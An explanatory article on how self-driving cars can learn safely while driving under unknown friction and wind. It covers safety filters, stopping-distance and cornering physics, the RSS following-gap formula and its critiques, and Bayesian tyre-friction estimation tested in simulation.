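# Safe online learning in self-driving cars under unknown friction and wind

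## What it means for a car to learn while it drives

A self-driving car learns online when, while driving, it uses the data it collects to update a model of its own motion or its driving rule. The learning is safe if the car stays within its safety limits throughout, including the first minutes, when it has hardly any data. The subject draws on control theory, in which engineers design controllers from a mathematical model of a machine, and on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by acting and recording the reward or penalty for each action.

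*Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025) uses a self-driving car that learns while it drives as its motivating example. The car uses online reinforcement learning to navigate a new environment in real time. It must adjust its speed and acceleration to wind and road friction that nobody could specify in advance, without crashing. The example takes up only a few sentences of the introduction. The paper's mathematics concerns a far simpler system, whose state is a single number, and how much of it carries over to a car is an open question.

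Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) distinguish online from offline learning in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of the field. In offline learning, engineers record each trial and update the model in a batch before the next one. A company that collects logs from its cars and sends out new software a month later is learning offline, even if its cars are called learning cars.

### State, command and dynamics at a wet bend

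A car is approaching a bend on a country road in the rain. Its state is the list of quantities that, together with the commands, determines where it will be a moment later. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses five such quantities for a car on a small test track: two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. The commands are a forward acceleration and an angular acceleration, each between fixed limits. The dynamics are the rule that turns the present state and command into the next state.

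In that model the car accelerates exactly as commanded, because the equations don't include tyres or weather. This assumption fails at the wet bend, where the car slows less than the controller commanded, or a gust from the side pushes it towards the verge.

Schiffer and Janson write the dynamics of their system in one line:

$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t + w_t$

Here $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_t$ is the command and $w_t$ is a random push. The number $a$ sets how much of the present state carries over to the next step, and $b$ sets how strongly the command acts. At the start, the controller has the probability distribution of the pushes but not the values of $a$ and $b$. The equation leaves out at least two features of real driving. Friction limits how hard a car can brake, but the brakes work as expected up to that limit, whereas a smaller $b$ would weaken them at every command. The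 equation also assumes that the pushes average out to zero, which suits gusts but not a steady headwind.

A policy, or controller, is the rule that picks a command for each state. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a low total cost, which for the car might add up lost time, harsh braking and distance from the middle of the lane. During this search, the program has to divide its effort between exploiting, such as taking the bend at the speed that looks best from the data so far, and exploring, such as braking harder than necessary on the straight to see whether the tyres hold. Brunke and colleagues note that learning usually starts with random actions and improves afterwards, and that the exploratory actions may be unsafe. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the safety of autonomous systems, also warns that trial and error in unknown states can end in catastrophic failure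 during learning.

A crash during learning hardly matters in a simulator, because the program puts the car back at the start and the crash becomes one more data point. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a machine in the real world gets one continuous run, with no resets or only very costly ones. It also notes that much of the work on reinforcement learning with constraints guarantees safety for the finished policy but not for the runs that produced it. Such a guarantee doesn't cover a car on a public road while it is still learning.

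### Learning parameters, a model or a policy

"The car learns" can mean quite different things, and the safety problem depends heavily on which of them is meant.

The most modest version is parameter learning. An engineer writes down the equations of the car and leaves a few numbers to be learned, such as the friction coefficient μ (the largest horizontal tyre force divided by the load on the tyre) and the force of the wind. Control theorists have long studied this as adaptive control. It suits safety arguments well because the uncertainty is a range for each of a few physical quantities, so one can check whether a command would be acceptable for every value in those ranges. But if a film of water lifts the tyre off the asphalt in a way the equations do not describe, no value of μ will be right. Brunke and colleagues observe that adaptive control depends on knowing the form of the uncertainty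 beforehand, that it tends to overfit to the latest observations, and that its estimates may not converge to the true values.

Model learning relaxes that commitment. The car fits a flexible function to the difference between what its equations predicted and what happened, often with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and gives a variance for each prediction. This function can capture effects that nobody thought to include in the equations. But the error now varies with speed, steering and braking, and it is largest where the car has not yet driven, which may well include the bend ahead. Guarantees then need an assumption about how complex the unknown function can be. Prajapat and colleagues, for example, assume a known upper bound on a mathematical measure of its complexity. Such a bound seems hard to check for tyres on a wet road.

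In policy learning, the data change the driving rule itself, which is typically a neural network. After an update, the network may enter the wet bend faster than before, and it may contain no number that an engineer could read as its estimate of friction. Brunke and colleagues grade methods by how strongly they enforce safety limits: the limits always hold, hold with a stated probability, or are only encouraged, for example by penalizing dangerous actions. They find that methods which learn uncertain dynamics on top of a known model typically reach one of the two stronger grades, while reinforcement learning without such a model typically only encourages safety. An engineer can raise the grade by adding a separate check between the policy and the brakes. The safety argument then depends on the check, which usually needs a model of the car, so uncertainty about friction affects that argument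 too.

The name given to a method is not a reliable guide to what it learns. Schiffer and Janson call their subject reinforcement learning, but their algorithm estimates two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and computes a controller from them, so it is parameter learning in the sense above. Other projects mix the levels. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a method for a drifting car that learns a reference curvature for the path and the road's friction coefficient together, in real time. The planned next step was safe online learning on F1Tenth, a small-scale racing car.

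### Why "no collision now" is too weak

The obvious test of safety is whether the car has hit anything or left the road. Wang and colleagues call the states that pass this test the constraint set, and the rest the failure set. For their track car, the constraint set contains every state in which the car's position is between the track boundaries and its speed and turn rate are within their limits.

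A car that passes the test now may still be unsafe, because it cannot change its speed instantly. An action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. The simplest case is a car heading straight for a wall. If $v$ is its speed and $\bar{u}$ the strongest deceleration available, it needs a distance of $v^2/(2\bar{u})$ to stop. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) plots this distance against speed as a "braking parabola". A car closer to the wall than this distance will hit it even if it brakes as hard as it can.

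Researchers call such a condition an inevitable collision state. Formally, a state is an inevitable collision state if every feasible path from it eventually passes through a forbidden state. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) adapts this definition for aircraft near mountains.

A state is safe if it violates no limit and the car can still avoid violating one, for example by stopping in time. Wang and colleagues give the matching definition for sets. A set of states is safe if it lies inside the constraint set and if, from each of its members, some sequence of commands keeps the car in the set. They call the set control invariant when this holds for unlimited time. The definition requires only that such a sequence exists. The controller still has to choose it, and a single late braking command can take the car from a safe state to an unsafe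 one. A car can also stay safe without stopping. The track car in the tutorial has a minimum speed of 0.1 metres per second, so it is safe only where it can keep going round the track.

All this assumes that we know what the car can do. *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) reports that an accepted definition of safety in automated driving is avoiding states in which a collision is inevitable, and that this definition relies on a vehicle model that represents the real car. Unknown friction breaks that assumption. Suppose the car in the rain is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when a fallen tree comes into view 40 metres ahead. If the road allows a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop and its state is safe. If the road allows only 4, it needs 50 metres and the collision is already inevitable. The car's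 position and speed are the same in both cases, so whether its state is safe depends on the friction, which it has yet to learn.

### Safe before the data arrive

The car needs data about friction and wind to know which states are safe, but it has to drive to get that data, and it cannot drive safely without knowing which states are safe. In a companion paper with the same main title, Schiffer and Janson (2024) describe the task as a balance among exploration, exploitation and safety, where safety means both learning safely and learning enough to make later commands safe. A drone, in their example, cannot explore its dynamics by accelerating toward a building. They add that in many applications the safety limits must hold from the first step.

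According to the same paper, constraints on position are harder to satisfy than constraints on commands because the controller fully determines its commands, but the car's resulting position is still uncertain when it issues them.

Schiffer and Janson show that a controller in their system cannot be safe if it starts with no knowledge. If $a$ and $b$ may be any numbers and the random pushes follow a normal distribution, then any command at the first step after the start breaks the limits for some possible pair $(a, b)$. They therefore assume a known uncertainty set, which is a range of values that certainly contains the true $a$ and $b$. They also assume a starting controller that keeps the system inside its limits with a little room to spare, which the algorithm can use for experiments.

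For the car, the uncertainty set might range from ice to dry asphalt, and the starting controller might drive slowly and keep a long gap to the vehicle ahead. If the designer leaves ice out of the set, the car can drive faster but has no guarantee on ice. Including ice extends the guarantee to it, but the car must then take every bend slowly, even on a sunny afternoon, until the data rule ice out. Slow driving makes ice hard to rule out, because it uses little of the grip and so reveals little about how much grip is available.

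Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, try to do without both a prior model and a backup controller. When uncertainty is very high, there may be no command that passes the safety check. Their algorithm then explores to make the check passable again as fast as possible, and they prove that the system stays safe if the sampling frequency is high enough. This probably does not contradict the impossibility result, because with very frequent samples the state scarcely moves between measurements, whereas a single step in Schiffer and Janson's system can carry the state out of bounds. The condition is demanding for a car. A car two seconds from a bend can take only a limited number of measurements, and each reflects the grip under its own wheels rather than the grip in the bend.

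### The control loop

Most designs for a car of this kind come down to a loop of five steps. At the wet bend it runs as follows.

1. **Estimate.** From recent commands and the motion that followed them, the car computes its best values for friction and wind. Schiffer and Janson use regularised least squares, which picks the $a$ and $b$ that best reproduce the recorded steps, with a small penalty on large values.
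2. **Bound the error.** A best value may be wrong, so the car also computes how wrong it could plausibly be. The result is a new uncertainty set, which should be smaller than the old one and should still contain the truth with high probability.
3. **Choose a speed.** The planner looks for a speed and a line through the bend at low cost. It may plan for the best estimate and leave caution to the next step, as Schiffer and Janson's algorithm does. Or it may accept only plans that respect the limits for every model still possible and lead back to states already known to be safe, as in the method of Prajapat and colleagues.
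4. **Filter the command.** A safety filter checks each proposed command before it reaches the brakes or the steering. Wang and colleagues break the filter down into a monitor that judges the command, a fallback policy that can keep the car in the safe set, and an intervention scheme that overrides the command when the monitor rejects it.
5. **Collect data.** The car carries out the command and records what happened. The record is useful only if the commands vary enough to reveal the unknown quantities, a property called excitation. During its opening phase Schiffer and Janson's algorithm adds a small random amount, up or down, to every command for this purpose.

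The loop then repeats, though its parts need not run equally often. In the main phase of Schiffer and Janson's algorithm, the check on the command runs at every step, while the estimate may change only between rounds, each twice as long as the one before. Prajapat and colleagues instead update the model and replan whenever the system has collected a sufficiently informative measurement. As the uncertainty shrinks, their planner can choose less conservative plans.

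Most of the risk is in the second step, because the filter can only test a command against the values in the uncertainty set. If the true friction is lower than every friction value in the set, the filter will approve a speed too high for the bend, even though every part of the loop is working as designed.

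## How friction and wind limit speed, braking and following distance

If the car approaching the wet bend had exact values for the friction coefficient μ and the wind, it could use ordinary mechanics to calculate how hard it can brake, how fast it can take the bend and how closely it can follow another car.

The only outside forces that change a car's motion come from the air, from gravity on a slope, and from the road through the tyres. On a flat road the tyres together carry the car's weight, $mg$, where $m$ is its mass and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². By the definition of μ, the largest horizontal force they can produce is $\mu m g$. Dividing by $m$ gives the largest acceleration or deceleration they can produce, $\mu g$, so in this simple model a full car can brake as hard as an empty one. With μ at 0.9, a typical value for dry asphalt, the limit is 8.8 m/s². It falls to 4.9 m/s² on a wet road with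 μ at 0.5, 2.0 m/s² on snow at 0.2, and 1.0 m/s² on ice at 0.1.

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses friction coefficients (μ) of 0.8 for dry road, 0.4 for wet and 0.2 for snow in its simulations. These values are only rough guides. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that μ depends on the tyre as well as the road, can differ from one wheel to the next and exceeds 1 for some materials.

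### The friction circle

Braking and cornering draw on the same grip, because the limit applies to the total horizontal force in whatever direction it points. Let $a_x$ be the acceleration along the car's direction of travel and $a_y$ the acceleration sideways. Yang and colleagues write the limit as

$\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2} \le \mu g$

On a plot of $a_x$ against $a_y$, the accelerations that the tyres can deliver fill a circle of radius $\mu g$, called the friction circle. A car that uses 60 per cent of its grip for cornering still has 80 per cent of its full braking, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If cornering uses 95 per cent of the grip, 31 per cent of full braking remains, and if it uses all of the grip, even light braking makes the tyres slide.

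The circle also determines how far a car drifts sideways before it recovers. Suppose a car is moving towards the edge of its lane at 1 metre per second and begins to correct after half a second. The worst-case formula of Yang and colleagues adds the drift during the delay to the drift while the tyres stop the sideways motion with the grip left over from braking. Without braking, the total is about 0.56 metres on dry road and 0.75 metres on snow. If the car on snow is also using 90 per cent of its grip to brake, the total is 1.1 metres. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so braking that hard on snow would carry it over the line.

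The same team tested this coupling in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a car that had to stop behind another one braking hard. One controller obeyed all the safety limits but assumed dry grip and perfect visibility throughout. It succeeded in every run on dry road and in half of its 18 runs on snow. On snow it braked and steered harder than the grip allowed and left the lane, though it rarely came too close to the car in front. The version that adapted its limits to the conditions succeeded in every run. Its friction values matched those of the simulator, so the result shows how much knowing μ helps but gives little evidence of how well a real car could estimate it.

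### Stopping distance

During the response time $t_r$, before the brakes act, the car covers a distance $v t_r$ at its original speed $v$. Braking then takes the same distance as for the car heading for a wall, $v^2/(2\bar{u})$, because the car needs a time $v/\bar{u}$ to stop and its average speed meanwhile is $v/2$. On a flat road the strongest deceleration $\bar{u}$ is $\mu g$, so the whole stopping distance is

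$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_r + \dfrac{v^2}{2\mu g}$

The braking part alone comes to:

| Friction coefficient | From 50 km/h | From 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (dry asphalt) | 11 m | 44 m |
| 0.5 (wet road) | 20 m | 79 m |
| 0.2 (snow) | 49 m | 197 m |

A computer can respond faster than a person, but this shortens the stopping distance by less than snow lengthens it. With a response time of half a second, a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres before it brakes. *RSS Model Improvement Considering Road Conditions* (2023) assumes 1.7 seconds, a figure from driving-simulator research on human drivers, and in that time the car travels 47 metres. The faster response saves 33 metres, but snow adds 153 metres compared with dry asphalt.

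Slopes affect braking distance most where grip is poor. *RSS Model Improvement Considering Road Conditions* (2023) cites a formula from the American Association of State Highway Officials that adds the gradient to μ uphill and subtracts it downhill. On a 5 per cent descent, braking distance grows by about 6 per cent on dry asphalt and by a third on snow. On ice with μ at 0.1, a car on a 10 per cent descent cannot stop.

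Stopping distance also limits how fast a car can safely drive. Wang, Li and Sifakis (2020), in *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles*, prove that a car will not hit anything if it starts with enough room to stop and brakes as soon as its braking distance equals the free distance ahead, as long as nothing ahead is coming towards it. Their controller uses braking distances that engineers compute in advance, and these would have to change with the road surface.

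### Speed in a bend

A car that follows a curve of radius $r$ at speed $v$ accelerates towards the centre of the curve at $v^2/r$. On a flat road the tyres have to supply all of this. Setting it equal to $\mu g$ gives the highest cornering speed:

$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g r}$

For a bend of radius 100 metres, the maximum cornering speed is 107 km/h on dry asphalt, 80 km/h in the wet and 50 km/h on snow. Friction affects this speed less than it affects braking distance, because the speed depends on the square root of μ. Going from dry asphalt to snow makes the braking distance four and a half times as long, but reduces the cornering speed by only slightly more than half.

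No car should plan to drive at this limit, because it would have no grip left to brake for a fallen tree around the corner. The controller of Yang and colleagues penalises any plan in which cornering needs more than a set fraction of the grip. It uses the curvature of the road ahead, so it slows the car before the bend. If that fraction were 60 per cent, the car would take the wet bend at 62 km/h instead of 80, and would have 80 per cent of its braking force available throughout.

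### What the wind does

Air resists a car with a force that grows with the square of the speed at which the air meets it:

$F = \tfrac12\,\rho\,C_d A\,v_{\text{air}}^2$

Here $\rho$ is the density of air, about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, and $v_{\text{air}}$ is the car's speed relative to the air. The drag area $C_d A$ combines the size of the car's front with how streamlined its shape is.

A car of 1,500 kilograms with a drag area of 0.65 square metres, travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), experiences about 350 newtons of drag in still air. A headwind of 15 metres per second raises $v_{\text{air}}$ to 45 metres per second and the drag to 790 newtons. The extra 440 newtons slow the car at 0.3 m/s² unless the motor compensates. That deceleration is about 3 per cent of the maximum available from braking on dry asphalt, but 30 per cent of the maximum on ice with μ = 0.1.

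A headwind helps the car brake, but a tailwind of the same strength cuts the drag to about 90 newtons. This reduces deceleration by 0.18 m/s², which is 2 per cent of the tyres' braking on dry road and 18 per cent on ice. Once the car is moving more slowly than the wind, the air pushes it forward. A stopping distance calculated with normal air resistance is therefore slightly too short in a tailwind. The formula above leaves out drag, which gives it a small safety margin at high speed.

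In a crosswind, the tyres have to push sideways to keep the car in its lane. The force depends on the car's shape and the angle of the air. For example, suppose the wind blows at 15 metres per second from the side and the car's side-force area, the sideways counterpart of the drag area, is 2 square metres. The force is then about 1,350 newtons, enough to accelerate the car sideways at 0.9 m/s². Resisting it uses a tenth of the grip on dry asphalt and over 90 per cent on ice. There, the friction circle leaves only about 40 per cent of the braking.

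A steady crosswind needs only a constant steering correction. A gust is harder to handle because it acts before the controller can respond. If the car comes out from behind a wood into that crosswind, the wind can push it about 11 centimetres sideways in half a second and leave it drifting at nearly half a metre per second. Gusts also add more force than their speed suggests, because drag grows with the square of the airspeed. When the headwind in the earlier example rises from 15 to 25 metres per second, the drag increases by half.

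Crosswinds affect tall vehicles more because they have more side area for their weight, especially when empty. A 2,500-kilogram van with a side-force area of 8 square metres would need 2.2 m/s² of sideways grip in the same crosswind, more than snow can supply. The wind also pushes high on the body while the tyres resist at road level, so it tends to tip the van over, and better grip does not prevent that. Koopman and colleagues list high winds against a tall vehicle among the conditions that can disrupt hard braking.

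### Why wind and friction are different problems

The equation of motion treats wind and friction differently:

$m\,a = F_{\text{tyres}} + F_{\text{wind}}, \qquad |F_{\text{tyres}}| \le \mu m g$

Wind adds a force to the car, while friction caps the force that the car can command.

A car that underestimates the headwind by 440 newtons accelerates 0.3 m/s² less than intended, whatever acceleration it commands. It can detect the error immediately, even in gentle driving, and correct it with more power. A car that assumes μ is 0.5 when the true value is 0.2 may not detect the error for hours, because gentle braking at 1.5 m/s² still works as expected. If a child then runs into the road and the car commands 4 m/s², it gets only 2, and a stronger command would not help.

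The effects of friction and wind can also combine, because a car counters the wind through its tyres. On ice with μ at 0.1, a front-wheel-drive car of 1,500 kilograms with half its weight on the driven wheels can push itself forward with at most about 740 newtons. It could not hold 30 metres per second against the headwind above, however powerful its motor. For the same reason, the friction circle of Yang and colleagues, which is written in accelerations, is exact only when the force of the air is negligible. In a strong crosswind, the limit has to apply to the force of the tyres alone.

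### The gap to the car in front

A safe following distance depends on the brakes and grip of both cars. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the best-known formula for it. The formula is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind, into mathematical conditions. A car that meets them should never cause a crash, although other drivers may still crash into it.

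For two cars going the same way, the formula considers a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car keeps accelerating during its response time and then brakes with at least a guaranteed deceleration. The gap must cover the difference between the distances that the two cars need to stop:

$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r t_r + \tfrac12 a_r t_r^2 + \dfrac{(v_r + a_r t_r)^2}{2 b_r} - \dfrac{v_f^2}{2 b_f} \,\right]_+$

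Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $a_r$ is the rear car's largest acceleration, $b_r$ is the rear car's guaranteed braking, and $b_f$ is the strongest braking expected from the front car. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The formula does not contain μ, but Koopman and colleagues note that friction is implicit in it, since friction limits how hard both cars can brake.

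The table below applies the formula to two cars at 90 km/h with a response time of half a second. Each brakes at its friction limit, and μ is 0.9 on dry road and 0.1 on ice. The rear car can accelerate at up to 2.9 m/s² on dry road and 1.0 m/s² on ice.

| Rear car on | Front car on | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road | Dry road | 17 m |
| Ice | Ice | 25 m |
| Ice | Dry road | 308 m |
| Dry road | Ice | 0 m |

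If both cars are on ice, the gap grows by only 8 metres, because the front car cannot stop quickly either. The gap is much larger when the front car has good grip and the rear car does not, so it depends heavily on which car's braking a designer reduces in bad weather. *RSS Model Improvement Considering Road Conditions* scales the braking of both cars by the same friction ratio, which corresponds to the 25 metres. Yang and colleagues reduce only the rear car's braking, which would give about 308 metres if the front car kept its dry-road value.

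Assuming that two cars have equal grip is risky even when they are on the same road. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car that brakes in a cleared wheel track in the snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) notes that if the rear car underestimates the friction under the front car, it also underestimates how quickly that car can stop, and so keeps too small a gap.

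### A gap of zero and other objections

The zero in the last row cannot be right, because cars need some gap to be safe. Koopman and colleagues found that the formula compares only where the cars come to rest, so it misses collisions that happen while both are still slowing. A rear car with much better brakes can hit the front car this way, even though its calculated stopping point lies behind the front car's. The cars in that row need a gap of about 0.7 metres. If the front car is travelling at only 54 km/h, they need nearly 15 metres, but the formula still gives zero.

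The original proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Koopman and colleagues resolved this by adding a second condition, that the rear car must stay behind the front car at every moment, and taking the larger of the two distances. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating critical test scenarios, also uses the maximum of two such conditions.

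Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the formula needs $b_r$ and $b_f$, and the rear car has only uncertain estimates of both. Its own brakes may be hot or wet, and its tyres may be cold or worn. The front car may have better tyres or brakes than standard. Most cars are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, or 9.8 m/s², but some on public roads probably can. Cornering also uses some of the tyres' grip, which leaves less for braking, and the surface may change partway through the stop.

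For two cars at 90 km/h, the gap calculated in the same paper ranges from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how hard each car can brake. The longest gap is for a rear car that can brake at only 0.05 g, following one that can effectively stop instantly. A car that always kept such a gap would be impractical on a dry summer road. Even a very long gap can fail to prevent a crash. In one of the paper's examples, the front car slides up the far side of an icy valley and then back down into the car behind.

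Intel, Mobileye's parent company, supported these critics' work and employed one of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had themselves conceded that a car cannot know exactly how hard the one in front can brake. If it assumes no limit, they wrote, it must treat every car ahead as if it were stationary, and traffic cannot flow. They proposed that regulators set reasonable values, with different ones for wet roads, ice and snow. The guarantee then holds only while real cars and roads stay within those values.

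Standards have partly followed this approach. In a presentation of its standard on assumptions about other road users, IEEE (2022) asks developers to assume a reasonably foreseeable upper bound on the braking of the vehicle ahead. The presentation cites a German rule under which a car may assume that vehicles in front slow by at most 10 m/s². That is about the most that ordinary tyres achieve on dry asphalt, so it is a cautious value for $b_f$ in snow. However, the standard covers the behaviour of other road users and does not specify what braking a car should assume for itself on ice. IEEE also places errors in perception and prediction outside the standard's scope.

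Koopman and colleagues proposed dividing the operating domain, the conditions in which the car may drive itself, into many small parts, which they call micro-operational design domains. One might cover flat, dry motorways and another icy hills. Engineers would prove a safe gap for the worst case within each part, and the car would switch between parts as conditions change. Koopman and colleagues did not want to put probability distributions into the formula instead, because RSS could then lose much of the benefit of a proof. Salvi, Weiß and colleagues later developed a smooth transition between such parts and reported that it preserved safety in simulated car following through changing weather. Each proof applies only while the car is actually in the conditions that part covers, so the car needs an estimate of the friction to select the right part.

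## Estimating friction and wind from the car's own motion

An ordinary car has no instrument that measures μ. Special sensors exist, but their high cost and difficult installation keep them out of most vehicles, according to *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (Oeltjen, Sobolewski and colleagues, 2025). A production car has a speed sensor for each wheel, a steering-angle sensor, accelerometers, and a gyroscope that measures how fast the car is turning. An estimator has to infer μ from these readings. Cameras can also recognise a wet or snowy surface, but this usually gives only a coarse estimate of friction.

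### Tyre slip

A tyre produces a braking force only if it turns slightly slower than free rolling would require. The rubber touching the road then stretches, and the stretched rubber pulls the car back. The slip ratio expresses this difference in speed as a fraction:

$\kappa = \dfrac{R\omega - v}{\max(R\omega,\, v)}$

Here $R$ is the radius of the tyre, $\omega$ is its rotation speed and $v$ is the speed of the wheel over the road. A freely rolling wheel has a slip ratio of 0, and a locked wheel on a moving car has a slip ratio of −1. In a bend, the corresponding quantity is the slip angle, the angle between the direction the wheel points and the direction it travels. A slip of one per cent is part of normal driving and does not mean the car is skidding.

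A plot of a tyre's force against its slip starts as an almost straight line, whose slope is called the tyre's stiffness. As the slip increases, parts of the contact patch begin to slide and the curve bends over. Its peak, μ times the load, is the largest force the tyre can produce. Vaskov, Quirynen and colleagues (2023), in *Friction-Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that normal driving stays on the straight part. A car usually reaches the bend only in an emergency or on a slippery surface.

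### Why gentle driving gives little information about grip

The brush model, a standard textbook description of a tyre, shows how little the surfaces differ on the straight part. It treats the tread as a row of bristles that bend before they slide. For a car braking on a flat road at a deceleration $a$, with all four tyres sharing the work equally, the size of the slip is

$|\kappa| = \dfrac{3\mu}{c}\left[1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{a}{\mu g}\right)^{1/3}\right]$

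The number $c$ is the stiffness divided by the load. With $c$ at 20, a plausible value, the first one per cent of slip produces a force of nearly 20 per cent of the load on dry asphalt. If the stiffness is the same on every surface, the slip comes to:

| Deceleration | Dry asphalt (μ = 0.9) | Wet road (μ = 0.5) | Snow (μ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 0.26% | 0.26% | 0.28% |
| 1.0 m/s² | 0.53% | 0.55% | 0.63% |
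| 1.5 m/s² | 0.81% | 0.86% | 1.15% |
| 1.9 m/s² | 1.05% | 1.13% | 2.05% |
| 4.0 m/s² | 2.46% | 3.23% | impossible |

At a deceleration of 0.5 m/s², slip on dry asphalt and snow differs by 0.02 percentage points, or 4 millimetres per second of wheel speed for a car travelling at 20 metres per second. One millimetre of wear on a tyre with a radius of 300 millimetres shifts the calculated slip by 0.33 points, which is more than the entire slip in the first row. Snow stands out clearly only at 1.9 m/s², when the tyres are already using 97 per cent of the available grip. Even then, a wet road is still hard to tell from a dry one.

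Engineers call this an identifiability problem because several values of μ explain the data equally well. Collecting more of the same data hardly helps, since even an hour of gentle braking only produces points where the curves for different surfaces coincide. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) describes friction as only weakly observable until the tyre reaches its peak force.

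Gentle driving gives a lower bound on friction. If a car slows at 3 m/s² on a flat road in still air, μ there was at least 0.31. This raises the bottom of the uncertainty set but not the top, so the car can rule out ice but can't tell whether it could brake at 5 or at 8 m/s². To find out, it would have to brake harder, either in an emergency or as a deliberate test.

One proposed solution is to drop the assumption that the stiffness is the same on every surface. If tyres were measurably softer on snow, the slope of the straight part could be used to identify the surface during gentle driving. Ojala reports that the slope does vary with the surface, but that estimates of it are noisy and it doesn't always correlate with friction. *Segmented Estimation of Road Adhesion Coefficient Based on Multimodal Vehicle Dynamics* (2025) also reports that the method needs few sensors and performs well,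 but has problems with robustness and calibration.

Vaskov and colleagues note that a tyre on wet asphalt may be stiff even though friction is low, so estimating grip from the slope would give too high a value. They argue that their version remains conservative because the estimated slope falls as the tyres approach their limit. That protects a car already cornering hard, but not one still driving gently towards a wet bend and adjusting its speed for it.

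### A Bayesian estimator, step by step

Vaskov and colleagues estimate the whole force–slip curve while the car drives. Their Bayesian method starts with a range of plausible curves and, after each measurement, updates how probable each one is.

The estimator needs the slip angle to place a measurement on the curve. The slip angle depends on how fast the car is moving sideways, which no production sensor measures. This speed could be calculated from the tyre forces, but they depend on the unknown friction, so the estimator has to work out the car's motion and the tyre curve together. It repeats the following steps 100 times a second.

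1. It reads the steering angle, the turn rate and the sideways acceleration, and calculates the forward speed from the wheel speeds and the forward acceleration.
2. It holds 100 guesses, called particles, about the sideways speed and turn rate up to now. Each particle has its own version of the tyre curves for the front and rear wheels. In principle each curve is a Gaussian process. To save computing time, the program writes it as a sum of sine waves and learns how large each wave should be.
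3. For each particle, it calculates the slip angles, reads the tyre forces off that particle's curves and predicts the sideways acceleration and turn rate.
4. It compares the predictions with the sensor readings. Particles that predicted well gain weight in the average, and those that predicted badly lose it. The program also corrects the curves in each particle, using an exact formula.
5. It averages the particles by weight. The result is a mean curve and a variance at every slip angle.

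The variance is small at slip angles where the tyres have recently operated, and it grows towards and beyond the peak of the curve, where there are few data. This is useful in a safety argument because the controller receives a warning before it enters a part of the curve that the car has not tested. The planner, a form of model predictive control, uses the variance to leave extra room at the edge of the road.

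Vaskov and colleagues also built a simpler estimator that learns only the stiffness. When the tyres are near their grip limit, it fits a straight line from the origin to a point on the flattened part of the curve. It therefore underestimates the stiffness, which happens to make the controller more careful.

### From asphalt to snow in simulation

The main test, from 2023, took place entirely in simulation. A mid-size SUV made nine double lane changes, swerving out of its lane and back each time. The first three and last three were on dry asphalt, and the middle three were on snow. In 200 runs at each of two speeds, the simulator randomly varied tyre properties by up to 10 per cent on asphalt and 20 per cent on snow. It also added noise typical of cheap sensors.

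The surface changed on a straight stretch, where the tyres did not need to produce sideways force, so the change could not be detected from the data. The car therefore began its first lane change on snow with the curve it had learned on asphalt. Its slip angles were briefly larger than before, which provided the missing data. In the run that Vaskov and colleagues plot, the estimate settled in about one second, in which the car travels about 22 metres at 22 metres per second.

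The cost in the table combines errors in following the path with the effort of control, and lower is better.

| Controller | Mean cost at 19 m/s | Mean cost at 22 m/s | Worst run at 22 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned curve, using the variance | 0.94 | 2.19 | 2.87 |
| Learned curve, ignoring the variance | 0.92 | 557 | 72,626 |
| Learned stiffness, using the variance | 1.25 | 2.72 | 3.10 |
| Learned stiffness, ignoring the variance | 1.74 | 2.83 | 5.90 |
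| Fixed curve for snow | 3.33 | 4.39 | 5.05 |
| Exact curve, known in advance | 0.71 | 1.68 | 1.71 |

The table omits a controller with a fixed curve for asphalt because it lost control after every transition to snow. The controller that learned the curve and used its variance stayed within the road limits in every run at both speeds.

Ignoring the variance made almost no difference at 19 metres per second but greatly increased the average cost at 22. One run accounts for about two thirds of the total cost at the higher speed, so a few catastrophic failures probably explain the high average. Tests only at 19 metres per second would have missed the danger. At the higher speed, the controller relied on parts of the curve about which the estimator had little information.

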